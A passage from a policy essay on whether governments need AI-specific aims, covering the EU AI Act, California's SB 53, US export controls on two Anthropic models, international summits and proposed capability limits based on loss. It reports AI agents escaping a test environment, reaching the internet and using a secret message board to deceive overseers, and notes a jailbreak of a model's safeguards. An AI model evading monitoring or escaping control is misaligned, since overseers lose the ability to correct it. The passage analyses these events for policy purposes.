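Narayanan and Kapoor report that the two camps agree on transparency, auditing and "safe harbours" for safety research. Safe harbours legally protect researchers who look for faults in a company's AI in good faith. This is one side's account, but the other side's conduct gives it some support. OpenAI, which takes loss of control very seriously, has called for structured safety documents before major training runs, and it let two outside groups investigate the break-in.

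The agreement probably extends further for some measures than for others.

| Measure | What both camps could support | Where they would probably part |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Companies disclose serious incidents and how they test their models | How much to reveal about models that companies use only internally |
| **Auditing** | Outsiders check a company's safety claims | Whether a failed audit should block a model's release |
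| **Safe harbours** | Researchers can test models without fear of being sued | Whether companies should also release model weights for study |

The original essay lists other measures that Narayanan and Kapoor hope will win wide support, including whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and more technical experts in government. They treat open-weight releases and competition separately, because these would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They cautiously favour such policies for now, but want governments to be ready to reverse them.

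As of May 2026, proponents of this view had seen no concrete action from the American federal government, even on measures that people more alarmed about AI also support. They blame a political system with too many points where someone can block a decision. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Their complaint is good evidence for the premise that governments neglect AI's hazards, especially since they reject much of the alarm about those hazards. It also gives reason to doubt that a new official aim would end the neglect.

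## The aims that laws and international agreements set for AI

Governments have already adopted a few aims about AI itself, so we can check whether such aims reduce neglect. Most laws and agreements combine several aims. The table classifies the main ones by objective and by target.

| Instrument | Main objective | Kind of objective | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act: rules for uses** | Safe and fair treatment of people, and wider use of AI they can trust | Mostly general | AI systems, according to their use |
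| **EU AI Act: rules for the largest models** | Preventing harm on a large scale, including from loss of control | Mixed | The most capable general-purpose models |
| **UK sector regulators** | Each regulator's existing aims, such as patient safety | General | Conduct in a sector, whatever the technology |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Knowing what advanced AI can do and whether its safeguards work | AI-specific | Nothing, since it has no power to make rules |
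| **California's SB 53** | Preventing mass casualties and very large losses | Mostly general | Developers of frontier models |
| **US export-control order, June 2026** | National security, through safeguards that users cannot bypass | Mixed | Two Anthropic models |
| **Council of Europe convention on AI** | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | General | AI systems |
| **US–China talks, autumn 2026** | Human control of AI | AI-specific | Mainly military decisions, with no binding rule |

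### The EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the AI Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market, promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. Most of these aims are not specific to AI. Uptake is, because a Europe that hardly used AI would miss that aim even if its citizens were healthy and its market in everything else was thriving. The aim is for AI to spread, provided it is human-centric and trustworthy. The article does not mention keeping AI under human control.

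Most of the Act's rules apply to particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and a longer set of high-risk uses that includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and assisting in surgery. The Commission says these rules are needed because people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected applicant may struggle to show unfair treatment. It considers existing law "insufficient" for such problems. The aim is still fair treatment, and even the requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems serves a general purpose, since Article 14 presents it as a way to reduce risks to health, safety and rights.

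The Act comes closest to an aim about AI's own hazards in its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely, for instance by harming public health or security. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. *Article 55* requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Recital 110* shows that legislators had loss of control in mind, since it mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A code of practice for developers also names loss of control, but signing it is voluntary.

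Legislators had thought of the hazard, but they wrote these duties for products, which left a large gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before placing them on the market. The duties therefore probably did not cover the main model in the Hugging Face break-in.

In mid-2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Omnibus also added the ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and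 covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed those demands without fixing them. The delay also leaves in place the poor fit with liability and discrimination law that Herbosch criticised.

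The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were not delayed and have applied since August 2025, so developers of very large models must already assess those models' systemic risks. The Act's rules on CV-sorting software will not apply to employers for another year, though discrimination law protects applicants in the meantime.

### Britain's regulators and its testing institute

Britain has no general AI law. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own fields. A medical device regulator would therefore judge diagnostic AI, like any other device, by whether it is safe for patients.

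*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies 16 British laws, guidelines and strategies relevant to general-purpose AI. Their 12 binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on companies that build general-purpose models.

The AI Security Institute tests what AI models can do, how well their safeguards hold and how much they add to what a user could already achieve. In July 2026, it reported 19 events, across ten test runs, in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A health or finance regulator would have had no reason to run those tests. But the institute has no statutory mandate, tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and can't make a company change anything.

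Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has also looked beyond individual products. It has committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies to understand how the market for general-purpose models is developing. It needed no new aim to do this, because its work already covered market power.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its aim is mostly general, like that of the bill vetoed in 2024, but the law also specifies how the harm might happen, including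 through a model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally. Large developers must assess whether these models could get around oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. On this point, the law suits the incidents of 2026 better than the EU's law does.

Its reporting rules are weaker. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the deception clause applied, which depends partly on whether the agents' secret message board counts as deception.

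*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act likewise requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. An Illinois law of 2026 goes further and will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, while California will start to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. An auditor could discover, before an incident occurs, that a company's monitoring doesn't work. But if auditors check a company against the safety framework it wrote for itself, they will be only as useful as that framework.

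### Export controls as a substitute for an AI law

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, and the federal government had relied mainly on executive action. In its best-known intervention, it used a power created for other purposes.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*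 (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. This is Anthropic's account, and the government did not publish its own.

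On 26 June, the Commerce Secretary allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

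According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the directive's likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology with both civilian and military uses. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

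Officials' immediate aim was specific to AI, because they wanted the safeguards on a particular model to hold. Their deeper aim was national security. Export law did not suit either aim very well, because it distinguishes between people by nationality rather than by what they do with a model, and an American criminal who bypassed the safeguards would have been as dangerous as a foreign one.

The order shows that a government can act quickly without an official aim for AI. But officials were responding to possible misuse of a released product, a kind of problem national-security agencies are used to handling. OpenAI's unreleased agents had been reaching the internet since May, and an export rule gave officials no way to know about it.

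The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government will consider broader safety rules.

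The Trump administration has a clear aim for AI, which is to win. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence", his preferred name for frontier AI, "wins". This aim concerns AI itself, but it does not address AI's hazards and could give officials a reason to overlook them.

### Regulatory debt and a FINRA for AI

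Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology and the companies that sell it. They compare this to "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts taken to finish software on time. Each new feature built on messy code takes more work than the last, and eventually the programmers have to stop and rebuild.

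In their view, much of the debt is older than today's AI. Companies train models on data from the web and from data brokers, run them on a few companies' cloud platforms, and distribute them through search engines and app stores. Congress never dealt with the concentration, secrecy and surveillance in those markets, so rules for a few frontier developers would not address many of the problems that AI makes worse.

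The June order is a good example of regulatory debt because it used a nationality rule to address a flaw in a safeguard. The idea applies less well to negligence or contract law, which judges developed for people in general, so making a hospital pay for a careless automated booking under those laws isn't a stopgap. Even with narrower laws, some debt can be reasonable, as in programming, if the alternative is to do nothing for several years.

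Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. Only some of these rules address hazards specific to AI. Competition and privacy are old policy aims, so the proposal is largely to create a new institution that would pursue them more effectively.

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American securities brokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly disagreed, and criticised the idea of a national regulator for AI when he spoke privately with President Trump by phone.

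Self-regulation is attractive because the industry has the technical knowledge. But Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Better Markets, an American advocacy group, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with this supervision, and expects an AI version without a supervising agency to be weaker still.

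Congress had already decided what securities regulation is for, so FINRA did not have to. An AI body without a statute would have to choose its own aims, and its members would be companies whose products it might have to hold back. They would probably agree on preventing break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which embarrass the whole industry. They seem less likely to agree to limit their own market power.

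### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments can't regulate frontier models where companies build them, because none of those companies has its headquarters in their territory. Schwab and colleagues call the more influential of these jurisdictions "middle powers" and examined twenty of them, including France, Japan, Kenya, Peru and the EU.

In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search for a country found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. They used an AI model to help extract much of the text, checked its suggestions against the originals, and had outside experts verify the findings for each country.

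The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions. Only 85 (22%) are binding, and more than half of those come from the EU and Brazil. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, although EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany.

Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, but only the EU and South Korea make a duty depend on a property of the model. Korea's threshold is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet tests of how advanced and how dangerous it is. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk under the EU's rules but falls outside Korea's.

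The EU and Korea are also the only two that legally require developers to evaluate their models. (The paper's abstract mentions only the EU, but its detailed findings include Article 30 of Korea's AI law.) Only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents.

Few provisions anywhere require someone to test whether people can stop an AI system. Schwab and colleagues found four, three from the Australian state of New South Wales and one from India. Government agencies in New South Wales must assess whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. If the health ministry with the booking agent were in Sydney, it would have to make these checks even though its own target was shorter waits.

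The mapping has limits as evidence about neglect. It covers only provisions that concern general-purpose AI or the harms typical of it, so it leaves out ordinary negligence and employment law. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They recorded only what documents require, which can differ from what people do. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding provision.

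### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

International agreements first focused on AI's hazards and later turned to its uses. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration refers to unintended issues of control in almost the same words as Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act. A summit in Seoul in May 2024 kept the focus on hazards, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models.

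France, the next host, renamed the event the AI Action Summit. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which covered access to the technology, jobs, energy use and market concentration. Safety was still included but was no longer the main subject. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain complained that the statement did too little about national security and global governance. India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026 under the headings "people, planet and progress". Only one of its seven working groups was on safe and trusted AI.

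People who worry most about losing control of AI regard this as a retreat. It also reflects who took part. For a country with no frontier developer and too few doctors, a tool that diagnoses tuberculosis is more useful than a promise about models it cannot inspect. Schwab and colleagues note that for many governments, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is the more pressing half of the question.

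The United Nations has treated AI largely as a means to its existing goals. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a US-proposed resolution on using safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending hunger by 2030, are missions in Mazzucato's sense. In August 2025, the Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on governing it. The panel comes closer to serving an aim specific to AI, because its job is to find out what the technology does, whatever goal people use it for.

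The one binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Schwab and colleagues, it does not cover loss of control or help with making weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, campaigners tried to fill such gaps with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Negotiators would have little national law to copy, because 90 of the 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what it can do.

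Human control came up again in talks between the United States and China, the two countries that build the most capable models. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account of the talks, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

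China's phrase is about as specific to AI as a government's aim could be, but it comes with no way to measure or inspect compliance. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Even if both governments kept to it, a rule about military decisions would not cover AI agents that escape from a company's test environment. The incident channel might be more useful for such escapes, if each government learns of incidents at its own companies soon enough to report them.

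### Whether governments neglect what their aims leave out

Much of this record supports the premise that policymakers neglect hazards outside their goals. Among the provisions on risk assessment in the twenty jurisdictions, 21 mention fundamental rights and 11 mention loss of control. Only five require anyone to assess loss of control before a model's release, and all five come from the EU, where legislators had written concerns about control into the recitals. In Britain, the institute that studies AI as such recorded agents acting against real systems, while the binding rules dealt with online content and crime.

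Existing rules also tend to miss new hazards because only certain kinds of incident trigger them. Privacy regulators receive reports of data breaches, and financial regulators receive reports of fraud and failed services. Schwab and colleagues point out that even a serious AI failure may not trigger any duty to report if it causes none of these. An agent that quietly removes patients from a waiting list could be such a case.

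Dealing with familiar harms does not seem to require aims specific to AI. Legislators in several countries extended their criminal law to AI-generated sexual images without needing a theory of AI, and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told banks to report suspicious uses of deepfakes. Financial supervisors have more influence than most AI bodies because they inspect banks and can challenge those that ignore their guidance. Some financial rules also require firms to pool their incidents to find common causes, but none of the AI provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped does so.

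An AI-specific aim also achieves little when the body responsible for it has no power to act. Of the 31 public bodies the study identified as created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill. Britain's institute found dangerous behaviour but could only publish its findings. The Commerce Department, which had no special knowledge of AI safety, shut down two leading models in an evening.

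The two companies involved in the worst incident of 2026 detected it themselves; it was not discovered by any of these institutes or through any of these laws. AI-specific aims therefore deserve at most part of the credit for the attention that loss of control now receives. Concern about AI may also have led to the aims, since governments that already worried about AI were the most likely to adopt them.

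An aim of keeping AI under control would probably make the most difference to near misses, such as OpenAI's September escape. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. The strictest rule is a voluntary guideline for South Korean financial companies to tell their supervisor when a serious AI incident may be about to happen.

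## How aims for AI and other public aims can be combined

A government that adopts an aim about AI will still want shorter hospital queues and lower emissions, so it needs a rule for cases where its aims conflict. It could treat the AI aim as a limit, give it equal standing with other aims, or give it precedence. We can state each option as an exact rule.

### Three rules

Call an option's benefit to the government's missions *B* and its AI risk *R*.

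- **Limit:** choose the highest *B* among the options where *R* is no greater than a ceiling, *r*.
- **Weighted sum:** choose the highest *B* − *wR*, where *w* is how much benefit the government would give up to avoid one unit of risk.
- **Precedence:** choose the lowest *R*, and use *B* only to break ties.

Suppose one proposal would add 30 units of benefit but raise the chance of a serious failure next year from 0.9% to 1.1%. Another would add only 0.1 units and raise that chance from 0.1% to 0.9%.

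| Rule | 30 units, risk rises from 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.1 units, risk rises from 0.1% to 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit of 1%** | Reject | Accept |
| **Weighted sum, 10 units per percentage point** | Accept | Reject |
| **Precedence for low risk** | Reject | Reject |

The limit gives odd results here. It blocks a large benefit if a small rise in risk crosses it, but allows a much larger rise that stays under it and brings almost no benefit. The weighted sum avoids this, but it allows any risk if the benefit is large enough.

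Applying a limit also takes less information than applying a weighted sum. Officials only have to know whether an option is within the limit, so a rough estimate is enough unless the option is close to it. For a weighted sum, they have to estimate the size of both the benefit and the risk, then decide how much benefit justifies a given amount of risk, which people are likely to dispute.

Precedence seems to require the least of officials, who only have to rank the options by risk. But exact ties are rare, so a difference far too small to measure reliably could decide the choice. Officials could treat options within 0.1 percentage points of each other as tied, but then, when they compare options two at a time, each option could lose to another. Suppose A, B and C carry risks of 0.10%, 0.18% and 0.26%, and the riskier options bring more benefit. B beats A and C beats B on benefit, because each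 pair is tied on risk, but A beats C because the difference in their risks is too large to count as a tie.

### Twenty ministries and one model

These rules assume that one person decides for the whole government. In practice, ministries decide separately and may all buy the same model.

Suppose twenty ministries can each gain 2 units of benefit by deploying a model. Each deployment adds one percentage point to the chance of a shared failure, which would cause a loss of 1,000 units split equally among them.

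| One more deployment | In the ministry's accounts | For the whole government |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit** | 2 | 2 |
| **Expected cost** | 0.5 (1% of its 50 share) | 10 (1% of 1,000) |
| **Net result** | +1.5 | −8 |

Every ministry therefore deploys. Together they gain 40, but the chance of failure is now 20%, so their expected loss from failure is 200. Although each ministry has calculated its own position correctly, each can expect to be 8 worse off than if nobody had deployed.

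If the ministers met, they would all prefer a ban. But each could still gain 1.5 by breaking it while the others complied, so somebody would have to enforce it. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. *measuring is not enough anymore*, a forum post on AI risk, applies the same idea to the AI industry, arguing that companies and their investors gain from automating work while everyone else bears much of the risk.

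A common aim of keeping AI risk low would solve the problem if one official were responsible for the total risk. That official would weigh each deployment's expected loss of 10 against its benefit of 2 and refuse them all. But a badly chosen limit would not work. A ceiling of 5%, for example, would let five ministries go ahead, for a total gain of 10 and an expected loss of 50.

The finance ministry could get the same result with a general charge of 10 for each deployment, because no ministry would pay 10 to gain 2. (The exact charge would be 9.5, since each ministry already counts 0.5 of the cost.) The charge need not be limited to AI and could apply to anything that adds to the risk of a shared failure, such as twenty ministries running their payrolls from one data centre. The example therefore supports coordination more strongly than it supports an aim specific to AI.

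A charge also works better than a ban if some ministries benefit more than others. If the model were worth 15 to the ministry that runs ambulances, that ministry would pay the charge and deploy it, and the country would be better off by 5. Strict precedence for low risk would prevent this deployment. A 1% ceiling would allow one deployment, but if ministries applied in random order, it would probably go to a ministry that gained only 2.

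But somebody has to work out the charge. If officials thought that each deployment added only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the shared failure, they would set the charge at 1, and all twenty ministries would deploy. Even a government with no aim about AI would need people who study AI to estimate this added risk roughly correctly. And if the shared failure were a permanent loss of control, it's hard to see how anyone could arrive at a figure like 1,000 for the harm. A limit on the chance of such a failure would then make more sense than a charge.

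### Agencies that promoted what they policed

Whoever is responsible for the common aim may also have reasons to want the technology to spread. The United States has twice made one agency responsible for both pursuing such an aim and promoting a technology, and both times it later reversed that decision.

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to manage the "development, use, and control" of atomic energy, according to *Atomic Energy Commission*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, the NRC recounts, even supporters of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Congress abolished the AEC that year and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, which opened in January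 1975. A separate energy research agency took over development.

In a blog post about its own origins, the NRC (2014) credited this separation with "ensuring credible oversight". Congress also wanted more efficient management, which the Senate Committee on Government Operations report, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), gives as a purpose of the bill. Both new agencies then struggled to put the law into practice, according to an official history by Wellock and Boyle (2025).

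The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar dual mandate. A 1958 law required it to promote civil aviation and regulate its safety, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*. The mandate drew criticism after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. That October, Congress passed the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*. The act removed the FAA's functions related to promoting the airline industry, according to Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted*, but left the FAA as a single agency.

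Similarly, a health ministry that has promised shorter waits is a poor judge of whether to switch off the booking system that delivers them, so it seems wise to give that decision to someone else. But we can't judge how often dual mandates fail from two notorious cases, because we rarely hear about the ones that cause no trouble.

Separating regulation from promotion does not guarantee safety either. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, four years after the NRC opened. An agency with no duty to promote an industry can also still depend on that industry's knowledge. The FAA left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

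A regulator with only a safety aim can also be too strict, since nobody blames it for the power stations that companies never build. In 2024, Congress told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

In both cases, Congress wanted to protect public safety. It set up a regulator for one technology without adopting an aim about the technology itself. The history is therefore evidence for keeping AI's regulators separate from its promoters, but it does not show whether those regulators need an AI-specific aim.

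### Missions with a supervisor

IPPR's 2023 design for Britain keeps the two jobs apart but connects them. One pillar is a mission-based industrial strategy, which would use subsidies, taxes and public infrastructure to steer AI towards goals such as better public health. The other is a supervisory framework, with a new Advanced AI Monitoring Hub at its centre. (A third pillar, competition policy, would draw on the hub's technical staff.)

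The hub borrows from financial regulation. Bank supervisors can see detailed data on individual mortgages, because risks that look small at each bank may be large across the housing market. The hub could similarly query AI companies' usage data through a secure connection, to find out where organisations use advanced AI and what for. It would pass its findings to existing regulators, such as the Bank of England and the communications regulator Ofcom, and to the departments running the industrial strategy. It would also run scenarios, such as a failure of AI infrastructure that much of the economy relies on.

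This would help the twenty ministries a good deal. No single ministry can see that the other nineteen have bought the same model, but the hub could see this and estimate their shared risk. IPPR's list of risks includes this kind of failure, along with rising inequality and powerful systems that people cannot control.

The hub would cover "systemically important AI infrastructure", which IPPR would identify by a model's size, its capabilities, the importance of the decisions it is involved in, its number of users and the sensitivity of its training data. A system would qualify by strongly meeting one criterion or partly meeting several. Usage data would reveal little about a model that has no users yet, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in. But the hub would also examine how companies train their models and make them safe, so it might have spotted the problem.

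IPPR's design combines aims in more than one way. It would ban some uses of AI outright, such as social scoring. Its subsidies and taxes work more like a weighted sum of aims, because they make some uses cheaper than others without forbidding any. IPPR also counts the failure to use AI for public benefit as a harm, so its supervisors would have to watch for too little AI as well as too much. The paper does not specify how much weight each harm should get, which would be hard to decide without a measure of AI risk.

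### A limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A government might be able to measure such limits. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

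This is a moving limit on capability rather than risk, based on the assumption that more capable systems are harder to control. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not propose a figure, an inspector or a penalty.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

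*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/3), or 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness it. He published OpenAI's scores even though they help its competitors. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

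The computing thresholds in existing laws go out of date as companies find ways to train better models with less computing. Perplexity has an advantage here, because a measure of what a model has learned would not go out of date in this way. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That would put them below California's and South Korea's thresholds.

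### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main one is that loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The last column of the table applies an invented limit.

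| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score | Blocked by a rule against loss below 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.90 | 127 | No |
| **GPT-4.5** | About 0.88 | 137 | Yes |
| **o1** | About 0.90 | 142.5 | No |
| **o3** | About 0.90 | 149 | No |

The rule would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed two models that were more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A safety limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to block every dangerous model.

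The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had noticed the same weakness in OpenAI's data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. Pretraining has improved a great deal since, so he still considers loss worth tracking.

Loss is also easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no downside. For instance, it might leave some material out of pretraining and teach it later. Companies usually want good test scores, but a ceiling would give them a reason to score badly.

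A limit on pretraining could make models more dangerous because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes is more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), citing Kaplan's post in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

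These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for other measurements. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. The two companies disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have limits.

Comparing companies is even harder because each measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. An independent body could test every model on the same secret text, but it would need access to models that companies keep private. It would also have to decide where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

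### What a government could measure instead

The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that other measures of capability have no natural scale. If one person scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another scores 4, the first is not 50% better at maths. A rise from 127 to 137 on a capability index may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 137 to 147. This is a problem for a weighted sum, because a government can't say how many weeks of waiting one point is worth if the points differ in size. It is less of a problem for a limit, which only requires that more capable models get higher scores.

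The aim is control, which depends on more than capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models, yet it cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Kaplan would add direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitoring systems, along with measures of its capability after all its training and of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent auditors to work inside the companies. Lorica thinks progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

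Progress on some aims for AI is no harder to measure than hospital waiting times. Inspectors could order a company to halt a running AI agent and time how long it took. They could also plant 100 disguised violations in an agent's records and count how many the company's staff found. Companies might prepare for these checks, just as hospitals can manipulate their waiting lists.

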